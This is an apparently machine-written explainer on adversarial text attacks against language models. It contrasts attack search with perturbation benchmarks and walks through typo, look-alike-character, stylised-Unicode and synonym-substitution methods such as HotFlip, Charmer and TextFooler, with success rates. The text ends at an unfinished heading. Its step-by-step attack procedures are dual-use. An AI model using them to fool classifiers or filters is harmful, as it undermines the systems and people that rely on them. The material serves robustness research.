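# Typo and paraphrase attacks on language models: what they show about robustness to ordinary variation in text

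## What is an adversarial text attack, and how does it differ from a perturbation benchmark?

An adversarial text attack is a search for a small change to a text that makes a language model answer wrongly while a human reader would still answer correctly. The change might swap two letters, replace a word with a near-synonym or reword a whole sentence, and a program tries candidates against the model until one works. A perturbation benchmark is a test set whose items are altered by fixed rules, such as adding random typos, to measure how much a model's score changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds typos, extra spaces and paraphrases to well-known tests without searching for the versions that a particular model gets wrong. Both methods are said to measure "robustness", and they may edit the text in the same way. Their results can still differ widely,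 mostly because an attack succeeds if any one of the candidates it tries makes the model answer wrongly.

### Classifiers and tokens

Much of the research on text attacks has used text classifiers, programs that assign each text one of a few fixed labels. In sentiment classification, the labels are usually "positive" and "negative". *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes an attack on a model that had correctly labelled the film review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive. Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" switched the model's label to negative.

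Another common task is natural language inference. The model receives two sentences and decides whether the second is true given the first (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral). If the first is "Two children are playing football in the rain", then "Some children are playing" is an entailment, "Nobody is playing" is a contradiction and "The children are brothers" is neutral. The same ideas apply to a chatbot that answers exam questions or arithmetic problems, so long as someone can mark each answer right or wrong.

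Most language models process text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, rather than working on letters directly. Software called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and gives each one an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers for each integer and computes with those. Developers build the vocabulary from a large sample of text. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, a program repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, so common words become single tokens and rare words stay in pieces. "Dogs" may be one token or two ("dog" and "s"), depending on the tokeniser. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tokeniser built from web pages may even have a token for "teh", which one built from carefully edited text would probably lack.

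A typo can change a model's input more than a reader would guess. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", which is a single token, and "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. Models often recover anyway. Tsuji and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models dictionary definitions and had them name the word, using only definitions that each model answered correctly when the spelling was clean. With one stray character in the most important token, the 2-billion-parameter model still got 86% right and the 27-billion-parameter model got 95%.

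Pruthi and colleagues found that models using word pieces or characters were more vulnerable to misspellings than older models that worked on whole words, because they gave an attacker more distinct inputs to try. The whole-word models mapped every string outside their vocabulary to one "unknown" token, so most misspellings of a word became the same input. With word pieces or characters, nearly every misspelling becomes a new input.

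### What the attacker may do

A perturbation is a change to an input text that is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. An adversarial example is a perturbed input, found by searching against a model, that the model gets wrong although it got the original right. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some researchers don't require the model to have got the original right. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, whether or not it was made by changing an original.

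An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker can do, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted edits and budget. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim to have defended a model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A spammer wants a filter to pass spam as ordinary mail and gains nothing if it marks ordinary mail as spam. When there are only two labels, any given text has only one wrong label, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

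A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals and can use them to calculate which words matter most to the answer. A black-box attacker can only send texts and read the outputs, which may be just the label or include the model's confidence. The number of these queries is usually limited. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, across all kinds of data.

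Deciding which edits to permit is harder for text than for images, where researchers can state the limit much more simply. Pruthi and colleagues allowed four edits: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, and replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. They left alone the first and last letters of each word, all words of fewer than four letters, and very common words such as "the", because psychologists had found that people can read words whose inner letters are jumbled.

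### Why text has no invisible change

Adversarial examples became a large research topic through image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. This makes it easy to define the permitted edits as those that change no pixel by more than some small $\epsilon$. If a person cannot tell the edited image from the original, the correct label is still the same.

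Text offers no such guarantee. Characters are discrete, so a "b" cannot be changed by a tiny amount, and Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Look-alike characters come closest to being an exception. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same on most screens but have different codes, so they can produce different tokens. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that how well such a substitution fools a reader depends on the font.

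Limiting edit distance (the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another) in place of $\epsilon$ does not prevent large changes of meaning. "The sequel is now worth watching" and "The sequel is not worth watching" differ by one letter, and a model that labels them differently is right to do so. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that replacing characters or words can alter a sentence so much that people get it wrong too.

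Researchers who study text attacks therefore use a weaker condition, roughly what Gilmer and colleagues call a content-preserving perturbation. A reader may notice the change, but it must preserve the content. Morris and colleagues divide this condition into constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original and how suspicious the result looks. An attack's success rate then depends on how strictly researchers enforce these constraints, a problem that doesn't arise with a limit on pixel changes.

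Roth and colleagues describe any adversarial text attack as four components: a goal, a set of edits, constraints on the result, and a search method that decides which edits to try and in what order. A perturbation benchmark is more or less an attack without the search, with edits drawn at random or fixed in advance.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a text and $y$ its correct answer. Let $P(x)$ be the set of permitted versions of $x$, including $x$ itself. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average.

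Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right under every permitted edit:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in P(x)} \mathbb{1}[f(x') = y]\Big]$$

This measure is demanding because it scores the model by its worst result across all permitted versions of a text. If a text has a thousand permitted versions and the model gets 999 right, the text still counts as a failure.

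Average-case accuracy replaces the minimum with a second average, over versions drawn by some random rule $R$:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim R(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x') = y]\Big]$$

The same text now scores 0.999 if the rule draws all versions equally often. If $R$ draws only from $P(x)$, average-case accuracy cannot be lower than worst-case accuracy.

The remaining quantity is accuracy on text that people wrote. Let $D$ be the distribution of texts that some group of users actually produces, with their correct answers:

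$$A_{\text{people}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(x) = y]\big]$$

This formula contains no edits because the input is the writer's own text, with its spelling, dialect and phrasing. Often no clean original exists. If $D$ differs from the model's training data, that difference is a distribution shift. Neither of the other two quantities bounds $A_{\text{people}}$. It can be lower than worst-case accuracy if people write in ways that $P(x)$ leaves out, and higher than average-case accuracy if they make fewer errors than the random rule does.

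Attacks estimate a model's worst-case accuracy, and the estimate can be too high if the search isn't exhaustive. For a single edit, Pruthi and colleagues could try every permitted change. Two edits allow far more combinations, so they kept the single edit that had lowered the model's confidence most and searched only for a second edit to add to it. This search can miss a pair that would have worked, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no such pair exists, and true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the measured figure.

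Benchmarks with random edits estimate average-case accuracy by running the model on a sample of edits and taking the mean. This is much easier than finding the worst case, but the result depends on $R$, the distribution the edits are drawn from. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, compared two generators that both replace, insert, delete and transpose characters. One follows the keyboard layout and typing habits (a replaced letter becomes a neighbouring key, and swapped letters are typed with different hands), while the other ignores them. People who judged 15 English sentences from each found 10 of the keyboard-based ones natural on average, against about 5 of the others. The models also performed better on the keyboard-based typos. A figure for accuracy under random typos is therefore incomplete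 without a description of how the typos were generated.

Field data, such as customer messages with labels that people have checked, estimate $A_{\text{people}}$, at least for the users who wrote them.

### Fifty possible typos

Suppose a model answers every clean question in a test correctly, and each question has 50 places where a typo could go. Suppose each of these typos flips the answer with probability 2%, independently of the others. A benchmark that adds one random typo to each question will find 2% errors, so average-case accuracy is 98%. An attacker who may try all 50, one at a time, fails only if none of them works:

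$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The attack succeeds on about 64% of questions, and worst-case accuracy is about 36%. Both cases use the same model, questions and typos, and each altered question contains at most one typo. With 10 tries instead of 50, the attack succeeds on about 18% of questions.

Independence and the equal 2% chance are both assumptions made for illustration. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) found in *Adv-BERT* that typos in informative words do more damage than typos elsewhere. An attacker's success rate depends heavily on how the failures are distributed. If exactly one of each question's 50 typos causes an error, random typos still cause 2% errors, but an attacker who tries all 50 succeeds every time. If instead 2% of the questions fail under any typo and the rest never fail, the attacker succeeds on only 2% of questions, the same as random typos. An average-case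 accuracy of 98% can therefore go with any worst-case accuracy from 0 to 98%.

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared random typos with four typos selected by a search, on three sets of reasoning questions. Random typos lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points for Mistral-7B, 0.3 for Gemma-7B and 0.6 for Vicuna-33B. The selected typos lowered it by 11.9, 6.3 and 9.7 points. (The search for Vicuna-33B ran on another model, so a search on Vicuna itself might have lowered its accuracy further.) These models are old and weak by the standards of 2026, so the figures don't show how large the drops would be in current models. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) had already described classifiers that worst-case changes fool easily but random noise mostly does not.

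Some benchmarks fall between the two. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly under every one of several fixed, mild changes, such as altered capitals and common misspellings. This measures the worst case, as an attack does, but only over a short list of changes that were not chosen to make that particular model fail. With five fixed typos, the model in the example would fail on about 10% of questions. The benchmark's designers said that measuring adversarial robustness properly would take many queries adapted to each model, which they did not have the resources to run.

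### Attack success rate and adversarial training

Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of correctly answered inputs for which the attack finds a change that makes the model err. If the model's accuracy on clean text is $A_{\text{clean}}$ and the success rate is $s$, its accuracy after the attack is $A_{\text{clean}}(1 - s)$. Pruthi and colleagues used one chosen character edit per film review to cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from 90.3% to 45.8%, a success rate of about 49%. Two models with the same success rate can have quite different accuracies after the attack if one was more accurate on clean text.

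The most common defence is adversarial training: developers run an attack during training and add the perturbed inputs with their original, correct labels. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the aim as a minimum over a maximum. With $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters and $L$ for a loss that is high when the answer is wrong, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in P(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

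For text, the inner maximum is in practice the worst case the attack finds. Training on random typos replaces that maximum with an average, so it optimizes for average-case accuracy. Neither formula includes $D$, the text that users will write, although a developer who adds typos to the training data may care mainly about accuracy on that text. How much does a result on worst-case accuracy, average-case accuracy or accuracy on $D$ imply about the other two?

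## How do typo attacks find the letters to change?

A typo attack edits single characters in a text to change a model's answer. Most misspellings don't change the answer, and even a short text has too many possible misspellings to try them all. Attacks published since 2017 differ mainly in how they narrow the search. Some use the model's internals to estimate which edit would affect the answer most. Others first look for a word or position that matters to the answer, then misspell the text there.

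### Too many misspellings to try

Edit distance gives a way to count the candidates. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "Hello" as an example. A single deletion, replacement or insertion produces "Helo", "Hallo" or "Helloo", so each is at distance one. "Haloo" needs two replacements, so it is at distance two. Swapping two neighbouring letters also counts as two, although a typist would think of it as one mistake.

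A text of 50 characters has 101 places to edit: the 50 characters themselves and the 51 gaps before, between and after them. Suppose the alphabet has 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. Each place can then hold any of the 27 symbols or nothing, which makes 28 options. Putting nothing where a letter stood is a deletion, and putting a letter into a gap is an insertion. The number of texts within distance one is therefore at most

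$$28 \times 101 = 2{,}828$$

The true number is a little lower, because some of these options leave the text unchanged and others duplicate each other (deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo"). A second edit multiplies the bound by 28 × 103, since the first edit may have added a character, and raises it to about 8 million. A third edit raises it to about 24 billion. If a model can classify 1,000 texts a second, checking all single edits of this one short text takes three seconds, all pairs more than two hours, and all triples about nine months.

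Pruthi and colleagues limited their search for damaging typos in film reviews by allowing very few edits and by trying a second edit only on top of the most damaging first one. This roughly doubles the number of edits to test, whereas a full search would square it. BERT's accuracy was 45.8% after the first edit and 24.6% after the second, well below the 50% expected from guessing randomly between two labels.

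BERT's accuracy also depended on the kind of edit. With a single edit, it was 64.1% when the attacker could only swap letters, 59.2% when it could only drop them, 54.3% when it could only replace them with keyboard neighbours, and 46.2% when it could only add them. The attacker can try many more additions than swaps, so this ranking doesn't show that an added letter is more confusing than a swapped one.

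### Estimating the damage with a gradient

An attacker with access to the model's internals can score thousands of edits without running the model on each. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) did this with the gradient, which developers also use to train models. An attacker wants to raise the loss, which is high when the model's answer is wrong. For every number in the input, the gradient shows how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly.

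HotFlip was designed for models that read one character at a time. Such a model represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose place in the list identifies the character. Replacing "a" with "b" means lowering the entry for "a" from 1 to 0 and raising the entry for "b" from 0 to 1. Write $J$ for the loss and $x_{ij}^{(a)}$ for the entry that stands for character $a$ at position $j$ of word $i$. The estimated change in loss is then

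$$J(x') - J(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

The attack picks the position and the new character that make this difference largest.

In one example, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news item about Soweto, a South African township, marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier had correctly filed it under World news with 57% confidence. Suppose the gradient at the last letter of "mood" is −0.4 for "d", 0.3 for "k" and 1.8 for "P" (these numbers are invented). Changing "d" to "k" should then raise the loss by about 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7, and changing it to "P" by about 1.8 − (−0.4) = 2.2, so the attack selects "P". HotFlip did find this change in the real example, and with "mooP" the classifier filed the item under science and technology with 95% confidence.

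Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives the estimates for every possible flip. Testing each flip separately would take 1,300 runs for a 50-character text with an alphabet of 27 symbols. The same formula works for insertions and deletions if the program treats each one as a series of flips, because every later letter in the word moves by one place. The attack rejected any change that produced another word in the model's vocabulary, since a real word is more likely to alter the meaning.

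The formula is only an approximation. It extends a straight line from the current text, which works best for small changes, and going from 0 to 1 is not a small change. Roth and colleagues point out that the formula assumes a nearly linear loss and treats the rest of the text as fixed, and that probably neither assumption holds in most cases. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tested the estimate on a model that translates from German. They flipped the character with the best estimate in every word and compared the predicted rise in loss with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both put the texts in exactly the same order. That is good enough to find promising flips, though the flip with the highest estimate may not be the best one. Roth and colleagues describe a sensible compromise,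 in which the program uses the gradient to shortlist edits and then runs the model on each one.

HotFlip uses beam search to combine several edits. It keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts at each step, computes new gradients for each, and adds one more edit. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, it fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of items, even when Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues counted only mistakes that the model made with at least 90% confidence. A greedy search, which keeps only the best text at each step, did worse because it can't undo a first edit that looked good but turned out not to help.

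Choosing letters carefully helps less when the attacker can make many edits. In one of the translation experiments, which changed every word of the text, random edits did nearly as much harm as edits chosen by gradient. Deleting a random letter from each German word reduced the translations' BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation, out of 100) to 5.73, and deleting a letter chosen by gradient reduced it to 5.63. The gradient helped much more when the attacker had a specific goal, such as removing one word from the translation while leaving the rest intact.

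HotFlip's character edits don't carry over directly to most current language models, because these models take tokens as input rather than individual letters. The attacker therefore has no gradient for a single letter, and changing one letter can alter how the tokeniser splits the whole word.

### Ranking the words first

An attacker who can only query a model can still find out which words matter, by removing or masking each word and seeing how far the model's confidence falls. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, built the DeepWordBug attack on this idea. Let $F$ be the model's confidence in its original label and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the words of the text. Their simplest score for word $x_i$ is

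$$F(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) - F(x_1, \dots, \text{unknown}, \dots, x_n)$$

where "unknown" is the whole-word model's token for unfamiliar strings.

Two other scores use only part of the text. For the word "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score is the model's confidence on "This is definitely my favorite" minus its confidence on "This is definitely my". The tail score is its confidence on "favorite restaurant" minus its confidence on "restaurant". A fourth score adds the head score to a weighted tail score.

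DeepWordBug then misspells words in order of score, highest first, until it has used up its budget of edits. In each word, it swaps two letters, or replaces, deletes or inserts one at random. It doesn't check which misspelling works best, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

Gao and colleagues ranked words by the tail score and misspelled the highest-ranked ones, with up to 30 edits per text. Across eight collections of texts, this removed an average of 68% of a whole-word model's accuracy. Misspelling randomly chosen words removed only 6.8%, so the ranking accounted for nearly all of the loss. Thirty edits is a large allowance, though, since the items in AG-News, a collection of news texts that models sort into four topics, average only about 41 words.

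*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) refined both halves of the method. For long documents, its black-box attack first runs the model on each sentence separately. It skips sentences whose label differs from the whole document's and sorts the rest by the model's confidence. Within each remaining sentence, it ranks words by the effect of deleting each one. It then makes five altered versions, called bugs, of the top word. For "foolish" these might be "f oolish" (a space inserted), "folish" (a letter deleted), "fooilsh" (two letters swapped), "fo0lish" (a look-alike character) and "silly" (a word with a similar meaning). The attack runs the model on all five, keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and moves to the next word. It continues until the label changes, but fails if an automatic measure of similarity to the original falls below a set threshold.

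Trying the five versions let the attack change far fewer words. Li and colleagues tested it on film reviews against commercial services that classify sentiment. Against Amazon's service, it succeeded on every review it attacked while changing 1.2% of the words, whereas DeepWordBug changed 10% and succeeded on 68.1%. Against Google's service, it succeeded on 70.1% of reviews and DeepWordBug on 43.6%. In one case, a space inside "weak" and look-alike characters in "Unfortunately" and "terrible" changed Amazon's classification of a review from 100% negative to 89% positive. These results are for the services as they were in 2018, and Li and colleagues reported the problem to the companies. In separate tests on six classifiers they had trained, changing a random 10% of the words flipped the label of at most 2.7% of texts.

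### Testing each position with a dummy character

Ranking whole words gives only a rough idea of where changing a single letter will do harm. It also leaves out the gaps between words, where an inserted space or letter can change how the model splits the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' attack, Charmer, ranks positions in the text instead.

It starts by placing an empty slot between all the characters, so that "Hello" becomes a row of 11 slots, five with letters and six without. Every insertion, deletion or replacement is now a change to one slot. The attack then repeats the following steps:

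1. Put a test character, in practice a space, into each slot in turn and run the model. If the slot already holds a space, delete it. Record how much each change raises the loss.
2. Keep the 20 slots where the loss was highest.
3. Try every character in the alphabet in each of those slots, as well as leaving the slot empty.
4. Keep the text with the highest loss. If the model still answers correctly, begin again from this text.

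For the 50-character text, the first step takes 101 runs and the third takes 20 × 28 = 560. One round takes 661 runs instead of 2,828, and two rounds take about 1,300 instead of 8 million. For a single edit, the number of runs avoided grows with the length of the text, because the third step takes the same number of runs for any length. The loss in this attack is the model's score for the highest-scoring wrong label minus its score for the right one, so the attack succeeds once the loss rises above zero.

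Charmer ranks the slots again after every edit, whereas DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words only once, at the start. Ranking again is useful because an edit can change which letters matter. For example, if two words both support the correct label, misspelling one can make the other more important. But Charmer still picks the best single edit at each step, so it can miss two edits that only work together.

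Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the main typo attacks on the same BERT model, trained to sort AG-News items by topic:

| Attack | Success rate | Average edit distance | Average time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 50.9% | 19.8 | 1.5 s |
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.8 s |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.0% | 6.3 | 49.5 s |
| Charmer, keeping 1 slot | 95.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 s |
| Charmer, keeping 20 slots | 98.5% | 3.7 | 8.7 s |

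TextBugger performed worse than DeepWordBug here, although Li and colleagues had found the opposite. This may be because TextBugger limits how much a text can differ from the original. Its texts scored 0.90 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.78 for DeepWordBug.

Average edit distances can also be misleading, because an attack that fails on all the difficult texts can have a low average. On a task where BERT classifies whether a sentence answers a question, the attack of Pruthi and colleagues averaged only 1.6 edits but worked on 17.7% of the texts. Charmer averaged 1.9 edits and worked on 97.7%.

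Charmer also had more freedom, since it could change the first and last letters of words, insert spaces and use any character that occurs in the dataset. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested it on film reviews under Pruthi and colleagues' limits on which letters could change, with only lowercase letters and at most one edit per word. Its success rate against an unprotected BERT fell only from 100% to 96.7%. The restrictions matter far more when a spelling corrector processes the text before it reaches the model.

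### Why one letter can matter so much

A single edit can flip a model's answer only if the answer depends heavily on the edited word, so nearly all these attacks begin by looking for such words or positions. How an edit damages a word depends on how the model processes text.

When a misspelling turns a word into the "unknown" token, a whole-word model can no longer use what it learned about that word. Gao and colleagues note that there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, while a model's dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so a random misspelling almost never produces another word in the dictionary. As a result, their four kinds of misspelling did similar damage per word changed.

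Models that read characters keep more of a misspelled word, but typos can still mislead them. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues took the list of numbers such a model uses to represent a word and searched for the words with the most similar lists. When they changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the top five. When they changed "talk" to "taln", the nearest words were "tall" and "tale". The model had learned to build a word's meaning from its spelling, so changing one letter led it to a different meaning.

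A typo can split a familiar word into rarer tokens, as when "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", and the model then has to infer the word from context. If this splitting causes the harm, edits that create more tokens should lead to a larger loss of correct answers. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested 16 kinds of character change on three models and found this pattern, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.96. One model lost 72% of its correct answers when an invisible space followed every character, but only 2.6% with an invisible mark that reverses the direction of the text.

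This is good evidence that the token sequence matters more than what a reader can see, but it doesn't isolate token-breaking as the cause, because the changes that added the most tokens also tended to alter the most characters. For example, replacing every letter that has a Cyrillic look-alike reduced the same model's correct answers by 57%, while ten percent look-alikes reduced them by 5.7%.

### Stylised letters and larger models

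Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the faster variant of Charmer on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a chatbot Meta released in 2023. The attack flipped 95.5% of film-review labels with 2.6 edits on average, while DeepWordBug flipped 50.8%.

More recent attacks use characters that look like decorated letters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, includes bold, circled and squared versions of the alphabet, which people use on social media for emphasis. A reader sees the same word in a different font, but the tokeniser receives different characters. Restyling an eight-letter word counts as eight edits, so a limit on edit distance would rule out many of these attacks even though the words remain easy to read.

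Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Style Attack Disguise*, combined this with a ranking that accounts for the tokeniser. Each word gets two scores. The first is how much the sentence's meaning changes when the word is removed, as measured by a separate model. The second is the number of tokens in the stylised word divided by the number in the original, averaged over several styles. The attack adds the two scores with equal weight, so it favours important words that split into more tokens when stylised. It can compute this ranking without querying the target model. It then restyles the top word, queries the model, and restyles more words until the label changes or it has made 25 queries.

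On Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, the attack changed the label in 88 to 99% of cases, using 2 to 8 queries on average. These rates exclude texts for which the model's reply didn't follow the requested format. Restyling every word worked less well on these models than restyling a few. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a text entirely in odd characters may prompt a model to decode them, while a few odd words confuse it without prompting it to do so.

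The stylised letters can also carry meanings of their own. In one set, two symbols placed together form a flag, and an image generator given "cat" in these symbols drew flags instead of a cat. This failure differs from a broken token because the model recognises the characters but attaches the wrong meaning to them.

*TinyAttack* (Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu, 2026) tested five Unicode styles on a wider range of models. Performance fell by 29 to 92% on open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, and by 6 to 88.5% on the closed Gemini and GPT models. The drops on closed models vary so widely that a single average would be a poor measure of how vulnerable they are.

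An attacker can also use the same search for a different goal. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used typo searches to attack the confidence that a language model states in words. An attacker may want to lower that confidence even if the answer stays the same.

Ordinary typos still reduce the accuracy of models much larger than BERT, even when no search chooses them. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added keyboard typos by rule and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, lost 14.7 percentage points of accuracy in its thinking mode. That was 1.6 times the loss with reasoning switched off, although accuracy on clean text was almost the same in both modes. A search could well find typos that reduce accuracy further.

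## How do synonym and paraphrase attacks work?

A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms, and a paraphrase attack rewrites a phrase or a whole sentence. Much as in a typo attack, a program tries changes and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. Finding candidate changes is harder, though. A program can list every one-letter misspelling of "terrible" using only the alphabet, but to list its synonyms it needs some record of what words mean. It also needs a way to reject replacements that change the meaning of the sentence too much. The attacks differ mainly in how they find candidates and how they reject bad ones.

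### Synonyms from a word embedding

Early attacks took synonyms from word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, which a program learns from a large sample of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Similar lists alone are a poor guide to synonyms, because "good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts ("the food was ..."). Counter-fitting therefore adjusts the numbers to make the lists for known synonyms more similar and those for known antonyms less similar.

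Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, searched an embedding adjusted in this way. Their attack needs only the model's answers and confidence scores. Its basic step changes one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Take its eight nearest neighbours and drop any beyond a set distance.
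3. Keep the four that fit the surrounding words best, according to a separate language model.
4. Run the attacked model with each of these and keep the one that most raises its confidence in the wrong label.

The attack makes 60 altered versions of the original text by applying this step to it 60 times. It then improves them with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm draws pairs of versions as parents, favouring those that bring the model closer to the wrong label. A child takes each of its words at random from one of its parents, and the same step then changes one more word. Each new generation also keeps the best version so far unchanged. The attack fails if it hasn't produced the wrong label after 20 generations, or if it would have to change more than 20% of the words in a review.

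Combining parents lets the search merge changes it found separately. If one version has "horrific acting" and another has "horrific plot", a child can have both. A child can also get an original word back where a substitution didn't help, which a greedy search can't do.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word) that classified 90% of IMDB film reviews correctly. The attack succeeded on 97% of the correctly classified reviews, which would reduce the model's accuracy to about 3%. It changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the basic step greedily, without the genetic algorithm, succeeded on only 52%. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" became "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors". These changes and two others ("regarded" for "considered", "youngsters" for "kids") moved the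 model from 78% confidence in "negative" to 60% confidence in "positive".

The attack did less well on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, succeeding on 70% of pairs. The model's accuracy on SNLI was 83%. The attack could change only the second sentence of each pair, which averages nine words, and at most 25% of its words, so it could make about two substitutions.

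### One review sentence through TextFooler

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) ranked words instead of choosing them at random. They attacked a sentence from a film review that an LSTM had correctly labelled negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." They report only the original sentence and the finished attack, so the confidence figures and rejected candidates below are invented to show the steps in between.

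Their attack, TextFooler, scores words much as TextBugger does, by how far the model's confidence falls when each one is deleted. If the deletion changes the label, the attack adds the rise in confidence in the new label. With only two labels, this doubles the score, because their confidences sum to 1. Suppose the model is 95% confident that the full sentence is negative, 70% without "contrived", 80% without "totally" and 85% without "situations". These words score 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the attack tries them in that order. It skips very common words such as "the" and "in" to avoid damaging the grammar.

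For "contrived", the attack collects up to 50 neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding with a similarity of at least 0.7 (where 1 is the maximum). They might include "engineered", "fabricated" and "contrive". The attack uses a grammar tagger to remove "contrive", because it is a verb and "contrived" is an adjective in this sentence. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. It drops any candidate if the similarity between the two sentences falls below a preset threshold.

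The attack then runs the model on the sentences that remain. If any of them changes the label, it keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the word that lowers the confidence most and moves to the next word in the ranking. For example, "engineered" might lower the confidence from 95% to 78%, "fully" (for "totally") to 61%, and "circumstances" (for "situations") to 45%. The label is then positive, and the result is the sentence that Jin and colleagues report: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality."

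This sentence has 12 words, eight of which can be replaced. If each of the eight can stay as it is or be swapped for one of 50 candidates, there are 51⁸, or about 46 trillion, possible versions. TextFooler needs at most 413 queries to the model, with one for the original sentence, 12 for the deletions and 400 for the candidates. In practice, the filters remove many candidates and the attack often stops early. On review sentences averaging 20 words, it used an average of 166 queries against BERT and reduced the model's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%.

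Most of this damage depends on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words, chosen at random, BERT's accuracy on these sentences was 68.3%. The sentence-similarity filter makes the attack weaker. Without it, accuracy fell to 6.2%, but some of the substitutions were nonsense. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the filter was on and with "diction" when it was off.

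Older models did even worse than BERT. On full IMDB reviews, TextFooler cut an LSTM's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1% of the words. It cut the accuracy of a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words, to zero. When BERT had to tell real news from fake, its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model call a real article fake, but much harder to make it call a fake one real.

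### Letting a language model propose the words

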